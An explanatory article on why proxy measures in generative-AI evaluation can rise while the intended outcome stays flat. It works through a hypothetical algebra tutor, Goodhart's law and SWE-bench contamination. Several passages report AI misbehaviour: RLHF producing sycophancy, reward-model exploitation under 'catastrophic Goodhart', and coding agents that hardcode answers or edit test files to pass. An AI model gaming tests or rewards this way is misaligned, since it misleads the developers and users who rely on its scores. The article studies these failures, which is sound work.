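# Proxy measures in the evaluation of generative AI, and when improving them leaves the intended outcome unchanged

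## What do evaluations of generative AI measure, and what do those measures stand in for?

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images and other material in response to a request. Developers evaluate them to learn whether a new version is better than the old one, and customers evaluate them to learn whether they are worth paying for. Both ultimately want the target outcome, which is the result the system is meant to bring about, such as working software or a pupil who has learned something. Target outcomes are slow and expensive to observe, so evaluators usually measure a proxy, which is something easier to observe that they take as a sign of the outcome. A change to a system can improve the proxy more than it improves the target outcome, and the difference between the two improvements is called the proxy gap.

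### The chain behind one tutoring assistant

A hypothetical company turns a general language model into an algebra tutor for thirteen-year-olds, who type questions to it while they do their homework. The target outcome is that some months later the students can solve linear equations by themselves. The company cannot wait that long before every change to the product, so its staff rely on a chain of proxies.

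Evaluations of generative AI begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model answers a thousand algebra problems and a script counts the answers that match the key. This takes hours and costs little. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, cost more to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an evaluation on the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, but one run that was expected to cost about $20,000 was skipped.

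So far the company has seen a model solve problems. To conclude more, it must assume that these problems represent the algebra its pupils will meet, and that a model which solves well also teaches well. Both assumptions concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows its definition of a construct from social science: a quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calculator-free mathematics exam. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity,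 and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that better solving does not consistently come with better teaching on MathTutorBench, a benchmark of tutoring skill.

The company therefore tries to score the teaching itself. It takes a few hundred stored conversations, has the tutor write the next reply in each, and passes the replies to a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. The judge uses a rubric that covers whether the tutor located the mistake and whether it held back the answer. Each run again takes hours, but human experts first have to label enough replies to show how far the judge agrees with them. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a model judge's scores correlated with expert scores at r = 0.725, which is strong for this kind of work but leaves nearly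 half of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained. The closest real product to the invented tutor is Khanmigo, which the education nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates of Khanmigo's judges. The judge that looks for tutors giving away the final answer misses 29% of such cases, and the one that looks for mathematical errors misses 41%. Khan Academy corrects its estimates for these rates, but such corrections can't address the larger assumption that pupils learn from the replies experts approve of.

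User preference, meaning what people choose or rate highly when they see a system's answers, is the first measure in the chain to involve pupils. The company shows them two replies side by side and asks for a vote, or counts how often they press thumbs-up. Votes come in within days, though the company has to recruit voters or interrupt users. But a vote records how an explanation struck someone who does not yet know the algebra. Expert preference can also mislead. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise reviews of AI-written lesson plans for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. Separately, students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither, and took another test. Some models that did poorly on the study's leaderboards of teaching quality produced learning gains similar to those of the human tutors.

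Once the product is live, usage data accumulate within a week or two at almost no cost. A short survey can add pupils' own reports of whether the tutor helped them. Relying on these figures means assuming that pupils return to what does them good, and that they can tell learning from relief at having finished. The company's choice of usage figure also matters. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where 96% of students messaged the tutor at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practiced. In another study, described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), many students with access never logged on. Longer conversations are not always better, either. When Khan Academy moved a mathematics-checking component to a newer model, the number of turns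 per conversation fell by about 3.5%, while success on the next question rose by about 3.4%, though the margin of error was as large as the gain.

Assisted performance is closer to the target. After a few weeks, the gradebook contains homework marks that pupils earned with the tutor open, which the company can use at no extra cost. The pupils are solving algebra problems, but the tutor may have done some of the work, and using the marks to measure learning assumes that pupils can still succeed without it. Khan Academy relies less on this assumption by measuring what Udeshi and colleagues call next-item correctness, which is whether a pupil who has used Khanmigo gets the next question in the same exercise right without asking it again. This measure responds within one or two weeks, but it still covers only the same skill in the same sitting.

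The measure at the far end is unassisted performance, what a person can do without the AI after having used it. For the invented tutor, this would be a supervised algebra test in the spring, comparing pupils whom the company had randomly assigned in the autumn to the tutor or to ordinary homework. That requires the consent of schools, several hundred pupils and most of a year. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms and lasted eight weeks. Products can also change during a long trial, as when Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in the second year of the Tennessee trial. Northcutt and colleagues needed two months and 2,383 participants to measure immediate gains alone. One reason they give for not following students longer is that newer models would overtake the ones under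 test before the results came out. Even the spring test is a proxy if the intended outcome is that pupils can use algebra as adults.

Few studies of AI tutors measure whether people learn. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 reached at least a rating of teaching quality, 10 measured learning in people, and one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material. They add that these are not failure rates, because many of the papers did not set out to demonstrate learning.

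### Measuring with a proxy and optimizing it

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, treat evaluation methods as proxies that trade realism against cost. They consider cheap methods reasonable early in development, when the aim is to weed out inferior candidates, but would not excuse an organization for relying on them alone when making a model widely available.

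Optimization pressure is how hard people try to improve a measure by training on it, selecting by it or designing for it. People apply this pressure when they train models, choose among candidates, decide what to release, or decide what to buy.

Training is the most direct use of proxy measures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers commonly use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its answers earn high predicted approval. The reward model is a proxy for the raters, and the raters' approval is a proxy for benefit to the user. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. Adak and colleagues describe an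 experiment with simulated students in which training a tutor to get problems solved immediately made it give away more solutions.

A company can also optimize a proxy measure without training a model. If it tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score, that score reflects both the prompt's quality and luck. Khan Academy ran more than 40 live experiments in five months on models, prompts and other parts of its tutor.

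Release decisions often rest on A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the version. Random assignment does not ensure that the metric compared is the target outcome. According to Udeshi and colleagues, Khan Academy checks a change on stored data, runs it live for one or two weeks, and launches it if the metrics improve. They also report that when a change makes the tutor give away fewer answers, students may find new ways to get answers from it, which reverses some of the gain.

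Buyers also create pressure to improve proxy measures, because vendors have a strong incentive to improve any figure that helps them win contracts. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical organization deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports 32% faster ticket completion and a score of 89% on pass@k, which counts a programming task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Neither figure measures whether the code is secure or whether junior engineers are still learning their trade.

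The worry that pushing to improve a measure can make it less reliable predates generative AI. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. In the same period, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social indicators, adding that the pressure distorts the activity being measured as well as the measure. For example, achievement tests can be good indicators under normal teaching, but they lose that value and damage the teaching when scores become its goal. The popular wording, usually quoted as Goodhart's law, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is more absolute than what Goodhart wrote,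 and too absolute as a forecast, because how far a measure degrades depends on how it is tied to the outcome and how hard people push to improve it.

### Less improvement, no improvement and harm

People often say that a proxy "failed" without saying which of three quite different things happened. Suppose a new version of the algebra tutor raises homework marks by 0.30 standard deviations, a unit that expresses a change relative to the usual spread of pupils' scores and so allows comparison between tests. The proxy gap is then

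gap = (change in proxy) − (change in target outcome).

If spring test scores rise by 0.10, the gap is 0.20 and the pupils are still better off. If scores don't change, the gap is 0.30 and the improvement was only apparent. If they fall by 0.10, the gap is 0.40 and the company should go back to the old version. A gap alone therefore does not show whether the new version did harm. A tutor with a large gap may even be the better buy if its outcome gain is also larger.

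Studies provide possible examples of each result, some more certain than others. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment in which AI help raised accuracy on the next question and had a small positive effect on a short test a week later. This looks like a smaller improvement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no improvement. In a mathematical-proof course, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that earlier access to an AI tutor raised homework scores by 2.7 points and made no significant difference on two midterm exams. The estimated effect was negative on one midterm and positive on the other, so the results support only a claim of "no detectable improvement". As an example of harm, Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems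 but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside an experiment. After ChatGPT's release, students appeared to do better on mathematical word problems when unsupervised but did worse under supervision.

Medical statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a proxy associated with better outcomes, but still fails to help or does harm. Homework marks look like a safe proxy because students who do well on homework usually do well in exams.

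### Three failures in 28 cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj sort such failures by what the evaluation left out. In their May 2026 paper, they collect 28 cases from education, software engineering, healthcare and law, and identify three recurring faults.

Proxy displacement is their term for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something more complex without evidence that it is valid. In their software example, about 40% of the completions that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot produced in one study contained a known type of security weakness, which a test of whether the code runs correctly may not reveal. Temporal collapse means mistaking current performance, or performance with help, for lasting capability. Their example is mental-health chatbots. In a 2017 trial of Woebot, which belongs to an earlier generation of chatbots, users reported fewer symptoms after two to three weeks, but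 systematic reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of meaningful benefit at longer follow-up. The third fault, distributional concealment, occurs when a good average hides a group that does badly. With personalized learning software, students who start out behind may gain much less than stronger classmates, so average scores can rise while the gap between the groups widens. The invented algebra tutor could have all three faults at once.

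This is a useful vocabulary but weak evidence of how often proxies fail. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* is a position paper that argues for a different way of evaluating AI, and its cases were selected because a good score accompanied a poor result. It calls this gap systematic, but a collection of failures cannot show how many systems scored well and then worked. Several of the cases, including a criminal-sentencing score and a tenant-screening score, do not involve generative AI. The paper is also inconsistent. It gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and its main text reports that a hospital sepsis alert missed 67% of sepsis cases, while its table describes the outside validation of the same alert as showing "high or reasonable" performance.

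## Why can a measure that tracks an outcome rise while the outcome stays put?

The link between homework marks and exam results describes pupils before anyone tried to raise their homework marks. Selecting by a measure, or trying to improve it, can introduce luck, shortcuts and side effects that the old data hardly contained. Invented examples show how this happens, and a trial of heart drugs shows how badly a plausible proxy can mislead.

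### Picking the highest score

Suppose the tutoring company has 100 candidate prompts. Each has a true value V, which is how much pupils would learn with it, and a score P from a model judge. The score is the true value plus an error:

P = V + error

Let V follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with average 0 and variance 1, and let the error be normal too, unrelated to V, with average 0 and variance s². The company sees only P. True value accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variation in scores, so the best guess at V keeps that share of the score:

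E[V given P] = P/(1 + s²)

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If s = 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning prompt scores about 3.55, and its true value is half of that, 1.77. If the judge is noisier, with s = 2, the winner's score rises to about 5.6 but its true value falls to about 1.1.

| Error (s) | Correlation of P with V | Best of 100: score | Best of 100: true value | Best of 10,000: score | Best of 10,000: true value |
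|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

The winner's true value always equals the correlation times the true value of a perfect judge's pick. This kind of noise therefore reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Trying more candidates still helps, although it also widens the proxy gap.

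*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest version of the problem to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a score, as in the formula above. When every score is equally noisy, discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't change which prompt is chosen. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a prompt that scores 4 with s = 2 has an expected true value of 0.8, while a prompt that scores 2 with s = 0.5 has one of 1.6.

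### When a few errors are enormous

The gain depends on how quickly normal errors become rare as they get larger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines errors that become rare more slowly. In one case, the outcome is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional unit of size. If the average error is 1, the paper's formula gives an average outcome of 0.58 for candidates that score above 1, against 0.5 for a random pick. Raising the cut-off to 2, or even 200, selects candidates with higher scores but leaves their average outcome at 0.58, because it removes good and bad candidates in equal proportion. With an average error of 0.1, the average outcome levels off at 0.90, so a plateau isn't necessarily a bad result.

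Errors can also have heavy tails, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose a candidate's score of 10 is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10, because two large deviations are more likely together than a single one twice as large. If the likelihood of an error of size x instead falls off as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first, so the top score is more likely to reflect an extreme error than a high true value.

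*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the cut-off on the measure rises, the average true value of the candidates above it approaches that of candidates picked at random. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates above the cut-off grows without limit.

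When errors are heavy-tailed, moderate selection can still help, but selecting too narrowly does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that, for such errors, a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 14%. The rule would be far too cautious for normally distributed errors. In the table above, selecting the top 1 of 100 with a correlation of only 0.71 still produced a gain of 1.77.

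Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where a model earns an arbitrarily high reward but is no more useful than the model it started from. They focus on a safeguard in RLHF, the penalty developers usually apply when a model drifts from its original behavior. Developers measure this drift by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after training. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers mistakenly receives a reward above 1,000. Training that makes such answers 1% of the output raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.15. Rarer errors can require even less divergence. If rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, making them one answer in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases, the remaining answers are as good or as bad as before. If the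 errors were normally distributed with variance 1, making 1% of answers score above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000, so the penalty would prevent it.

Early evidence on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors was fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They caution that thin-tailed rewards only suggest thin-tailed errors, and that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

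When errors are independent of quality, selection can fail to improve the outcome, but it can't make the selected candidates worse on average than a random pick, because a higher true value always makes it easier to clear the cut-off. When errors depend on quality, selection can do worse than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues describe what amounts to a judge who scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so the gain stops. (The paper puts the limiting true value at 0, but working through the example gives 1, the top of the middling range.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the worst options have the largest errors and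 selection lowers the outcome without limit.

### Two ways to raise a score

So far, the company has only chosen among existing candidates. It can also change the tutor to raise its score, and then the proxy can rise without the outcome improving, even if the measurements contain no noise.

Suppose an hour spent on substance, such as better explanations of common mistakes, adds 1 point to both the proxy and the outcome. An hour spent on style, such as a warmer tone and neater formatting, adds 3 points to the proxy and nothing to the outcome. A team with ten hours that wants the highest proxy score spends all ten on style. The proxy rises by 30 points and the outcome doesn't change. Ten hours on substance would have added 10 points to each.

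Past data would not reveal this problem. If many teams split their time evenly but work different numbers of hours, a team that works h hours gains 2h on the proxy and h/2 on the outcome, so the two measures correlate perfectly across teams. That correlation depends on the even split, which a team abandons once it has a reason to chase the score. When a team switches from five hours on each kind of work to ten hours on style, its proxy gain rises from 20 to 30 and its outcome gain falls from 5 to 0.

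Economists have studied this problem in incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favor of the basic skills on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, both can happen, because a bonus affects how much people work and which tasks they work on.

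In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to move all those hours to speed, because doing so earns more money and takes no extra effort. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the homeowner can measure punctuality well.

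The result needs strong assumptions, namely that the tasks compete hour for hour and that the unmeasured one is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Leaving out the worker's aversion to risk, it comes to

best bonus = B₁ − d·B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how many units of unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If unmeasured work is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. But if practice in basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, d is negative. At d = −0.5 and equal values, the best bonus is 1.5, and rewarding the test score is a better idea than it looks.

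The fixed wage is hard to copy in AI development. A builder on a fixed wage still does some careful work, but a company improving an AI tutor needs some signal to decide which version to keep. The value of d still matters, and a correlation between the score and the outcome does not reveal it.

### Weak links in a chain

In the tutoring company's chain of proxies, each measure correlates positively with the next, from the benchmark to the spring test. If these correlations are only of ordinary strength, the benchmark score may not correlate positively with the spring test.

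Take three measures X, Y and Z, each rescaled to have average 0 and variance 1. X correlates with Y at a, and Z correlates with Y at b. Split X and Z into a part that follows Y and a remainder that doesn't:

X = aY + √(1 − a²)·U

Z = bY + √(1 − b²)·W

Here U and W have variance 1 and no correlation with Y. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives

corr(X, Z) = ab + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·corr(U, W)

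The correlation between the remainders can range from −1 to 1. With a = b = 0.7, the first term is 0.49 and the product of the square roots is 0.51, so the end-to-end correlation can range from −0.02 to 1.

The correlation between X and Z is near the low end of its possible range when whatever raises X without changing Y also lowers Z. For example, the judge may like long replies more than experts do, and long replies may bore pupils in a way that experts overlook. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives an example with three variables in which the first and second correlate with the third at 0.68 and 0.70, but with each other at −0.05, about as low as the formula permits. A column carried by Good Morning America reports that among New York Yankees batters, triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples did not correlate positively with home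 runs.

If a measure has a positive correlation a with an intermediate variable, which has a positive correlation b with the outcome, the measure is certain to correlate positively with the outcome only if a² + b² is greater than 1. When the two correlations are equal, each must be more than 0.71. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) extends this to any desired level. For example, guaranteeing a correlation of 0.5 between measure and outcome takes two equal links of 0.87. The model judge's scores in MMTutorBench correlated with experts' scores at 0.725, so the experts' scores would have to correlate with pupils' learning at more than 0.69 to guarantee a positive correlation between the judge's scores and learning. Longer chains need stronger links. With three links of 0.7, the correlation between measure and outcome can be as low as −0.73, and with four links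 of 0.9 it can be as low as −0.23.

Most chains will not reach these limits. *When is correlation transitive?* argues that when both links are positive, the ends still tend to correlate positively on average, though this isn't guaranteed. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlations multiply, so two links of 0.7 give 0.49 and five give 0.17. By the selection rule from earlier, if scores are normal, choosing the best of 100 tutors by a measure five such links away gains 0.42 standard deviations of the outcome, while measuring the outcome directly would gain 2.51. If the measure's correlation with the outcome were −0.02, choosing by it would gain nothing.

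### Surrogate endpoints and the heart-drug trial

A correlation, even a strong one, describes how two measures vary together, but a company that changes its tutor wants to know whether a change that moves one measure will move the other. Medical statisticians have worked on this question for decades, because trials that measure deaths are slow and large, and researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumor size.

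Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. To make this checkable, Prentice required that the surrogate predict the true endpoint and, more demandingly, that once the surrogate's history is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing:

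risk of the outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of the outcome, given surrogate

For the algebra tutor, this means that if two pupils have the same homework marks, they must have the same expected score on the spring test, even if only one of them used the tutor. Few teachers would expect this if the tutor supplies answers.

Whether a measure meets the condition depends as much on the treatment as on the measure. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, smoking histories might work for comparing anti-smoking lessons, but not pills meant to prevent lung cancer. By the same reasoning, homework marks could be a fair basis for comparing two ways of explaining fractions, but a bad one for deciding whether to hand out answers.

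Even a measure that satisfies Prentice's condition can rise while the outcome gets worse. Suppose spring results depend only on homework marks, so the condition holds exactly, and higher marks always go with better results. A mark of 0 leads to a result of 0, a mark of 1 to a result of 5, and a mark of 10 to a result of 6. Without the tutor, every pupil gets a mark of 1 and a result of 5. With it, half the pupils give up and get a mark of 0, while the other half get 10. The average mark rises from 1 to 5, but the average result falls from 5 to 3.

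This is the surrogate paradox, and in 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele listed three ways it can arise. The first is the one in the example just given, where the people whose surrogate improves are not the people for whom it matters. The second is a direct effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. If better homework adds 0.2 to the spring result but the lost practice takes away 0.3, pupils end up 0.1 worse off. The third is confounding, where a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome makes the surrogate look more useful than it is. Motivated pupils get good marks and good results, but raising marks doesn't make pupils more motivated.

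The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats arising in the lower chambers of the heart were more likely to die, so doctors had good reason to expect that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

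Most of the excess deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, with 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac deaths were also higher on the drugs, at 17 compared with 5, while deaths from other causes were not. The drugs seem to have harmed the heart directly, although the investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown. The case is strong because patients were randomly assigned to the drugs or placebo. Doctors who looked only at their patients' heart traces would have thought the treatment was working.

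*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines applied CAST's result too broadly, warning against a whole class of drugs in many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received the procedures that now restore blood flow. As Prentice's definition implies, a proxy that failed for one treatment and one group may work for another.

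### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into four types by mechanism. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the goal through a measure also selects for noise, as in the best-of-100 example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Heavy-tailed error also belongs in this category, because the highest scores come mostly from error even though the relationship between error and true value never changes.

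In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the outcome no longer holds. Suppose a lesson with h worked examples produces h − h²/20 units of learning. Over the range teachers normally use, zero to four examples, learning rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 3.2, so the number of examples seems an excellent proxy. Learning peaks at 5 units with ten examples, and a company that increases the number to twenty produces no learning. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of case, where a simplified rule was good enough for ordinary values, from a real change of regime, such as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds what it was designed for.

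Causal Goodhart results from intervening on something whose link to the goal is indirect. Style in the two-lever example is a pure case because it changes the proxy but not the goal. Confounding in VanderWeele's list is another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer ones that are no better. CAST fits this category best, though imperfectly, because the definition concerns a broken link between proxy and goal, while the drugs seem to have caused harm by a separate route.

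Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with different goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers and builders fit this type because they want different things from the people who set their rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve her own performance rating. If the school itself had altered the scores, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the case causal. The same distinction applies to the two levers. The problem is causal when a developer mistakes style for substance, but becomes adversarial for a customer whose vendor knows the difference.

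The chain of correlations fits none of the four types of Goodhart's law. If the two ends of the chain were never correlated, there is no correlation to break down, and a company can discover this by measuring both ends before it optimizes anything. The types also overlap in practice. For example, a vendor that submits its luckiest result from many attempts is using regressional Goodhart for adversarial purposes.

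### When pushing on a proxy helps

Proxies can still be useful, and some of the conditions for using them safely are common. A proxy works best for choosing among candidates that nobody designed with the score in mind, when its errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to quality. A company that writes twenty prompts, scores them once and keeps the best is close to this case, and can expect a gain in quality proportional to the correlation between score and quality. If its staff study the scores and rewrite the prompts to suit the judge, they can no longer use that correlation to predict the gain.

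When people work on the score directly, the outcome improves if improving it is the fastest way to raise the proxy. If an hour of style added 0.8 to the proxy instead of 3, a team that cared only about its score would spend all ten hours on substance. The outcome can also improve when style raises the proxy faster at first. If the first two hours of style add 3 each and further hours add nothing, the team spends two hours on style and eight on substance, which raises the proxy by 14 and the outcome by 8. Evaluators can therefore make a proxy safer by removing points that are easy to earn without improving the outcome, even if the proxy's correlation with the outcome stays the same.

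A change to a product is sure to improve the outcome if it affects the outcome only through the proxy, if raising the proxy causes better outcomes, and if the change lowers the proxy for nobody. The last condition failed for the pupils who gave up on their homework, and the average mark did not show this. The relationship between proxy and outcome also has to hold over the range that optimization reaches. A company with data on zero to four worked examples would have been right to try six, but would have needed new measurements of learning to know that it should stop at ten.

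## When a benchmark score rises, does more usable work come with it?

The benchmark is the first proxy in the tutoring company's chain and the furthest from the pupils. Developers also quote benchmark scores when they announce a new model. Researchers have compared these scores with usable results most closely in programming, because software projects already judge whether work is usable when the people who run them decide whether to accept a change to the code. The results suggest that higher scores usually bring more usable work, but much less than one would expect from the scores.

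### Bug reports with hidden tests

From 2024 until early 2026, developers of new models routinely reported a score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published this benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each problem is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes changes to the code, called a patch. A script then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest already pass on the old code and check whether the patch broke anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

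Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, engineers estimated that 39% of the fixes would take an experienced colleague less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django. Even a legitimate perfect score would therefore show only that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. That ability is useful, but engineers also design systems, add features and work out what vague requests mean.

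### Raising the score without improving the work

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can raise its score. It is hard to avoid when the problems come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a Django problem whose tests require a parameter named "edit_only" that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

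GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Recalling that many solutions from memory could produce a rise of that size without any gain in skill. But memory may not explain this rise, since earlier models may also have solved some of the same problems from memory.

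OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had been exposed to the problems, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised their scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison on two older coding benchmarks, where performance on the problems most similar to training data and on the least similar differed by 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may have another cause, because common problems can also be easy ones.

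Developers can also fit a model to the format of the test. On SWE-bench, a model works inside a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, edit them and run code. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models failed problems only because they could not operate the tools. Programmers who work in the same scaffold benefit from this kind of gain, but those who use something else may not.

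Tests can also check too little. Suppose a bug report describes a program that crashes on empty names and on names with accents, but the test tries only an empty name. A patch that fixes only the empty-name crash gets full credit. If a developer trains a model to pass tests like this one, the training doesn't reward the complete fix more than the partial one.

Finally, an agent can pass the tests without solving the task. Asked to write a function that sorts lists, it might store the right answers for the lists in the tests, or edit the test file so that everything passes. SWE-bench hides its tests, which makes this harder, but a model that remembers the original fix can still pass without seeing them. The rates measured in 2026 cover all inadequate work that passes, and do not separate deliberate gaming from honest mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,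 a July 2026 audit of a later benchmark, reports that 4% of tasks by one count, and 9% by another, have tests that would pass an incomplete fix. In a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced developers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, some because they did not fix the bug and others because they fixed it in a way that nobody wanted in the project.

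### What the maintainers would have accepted

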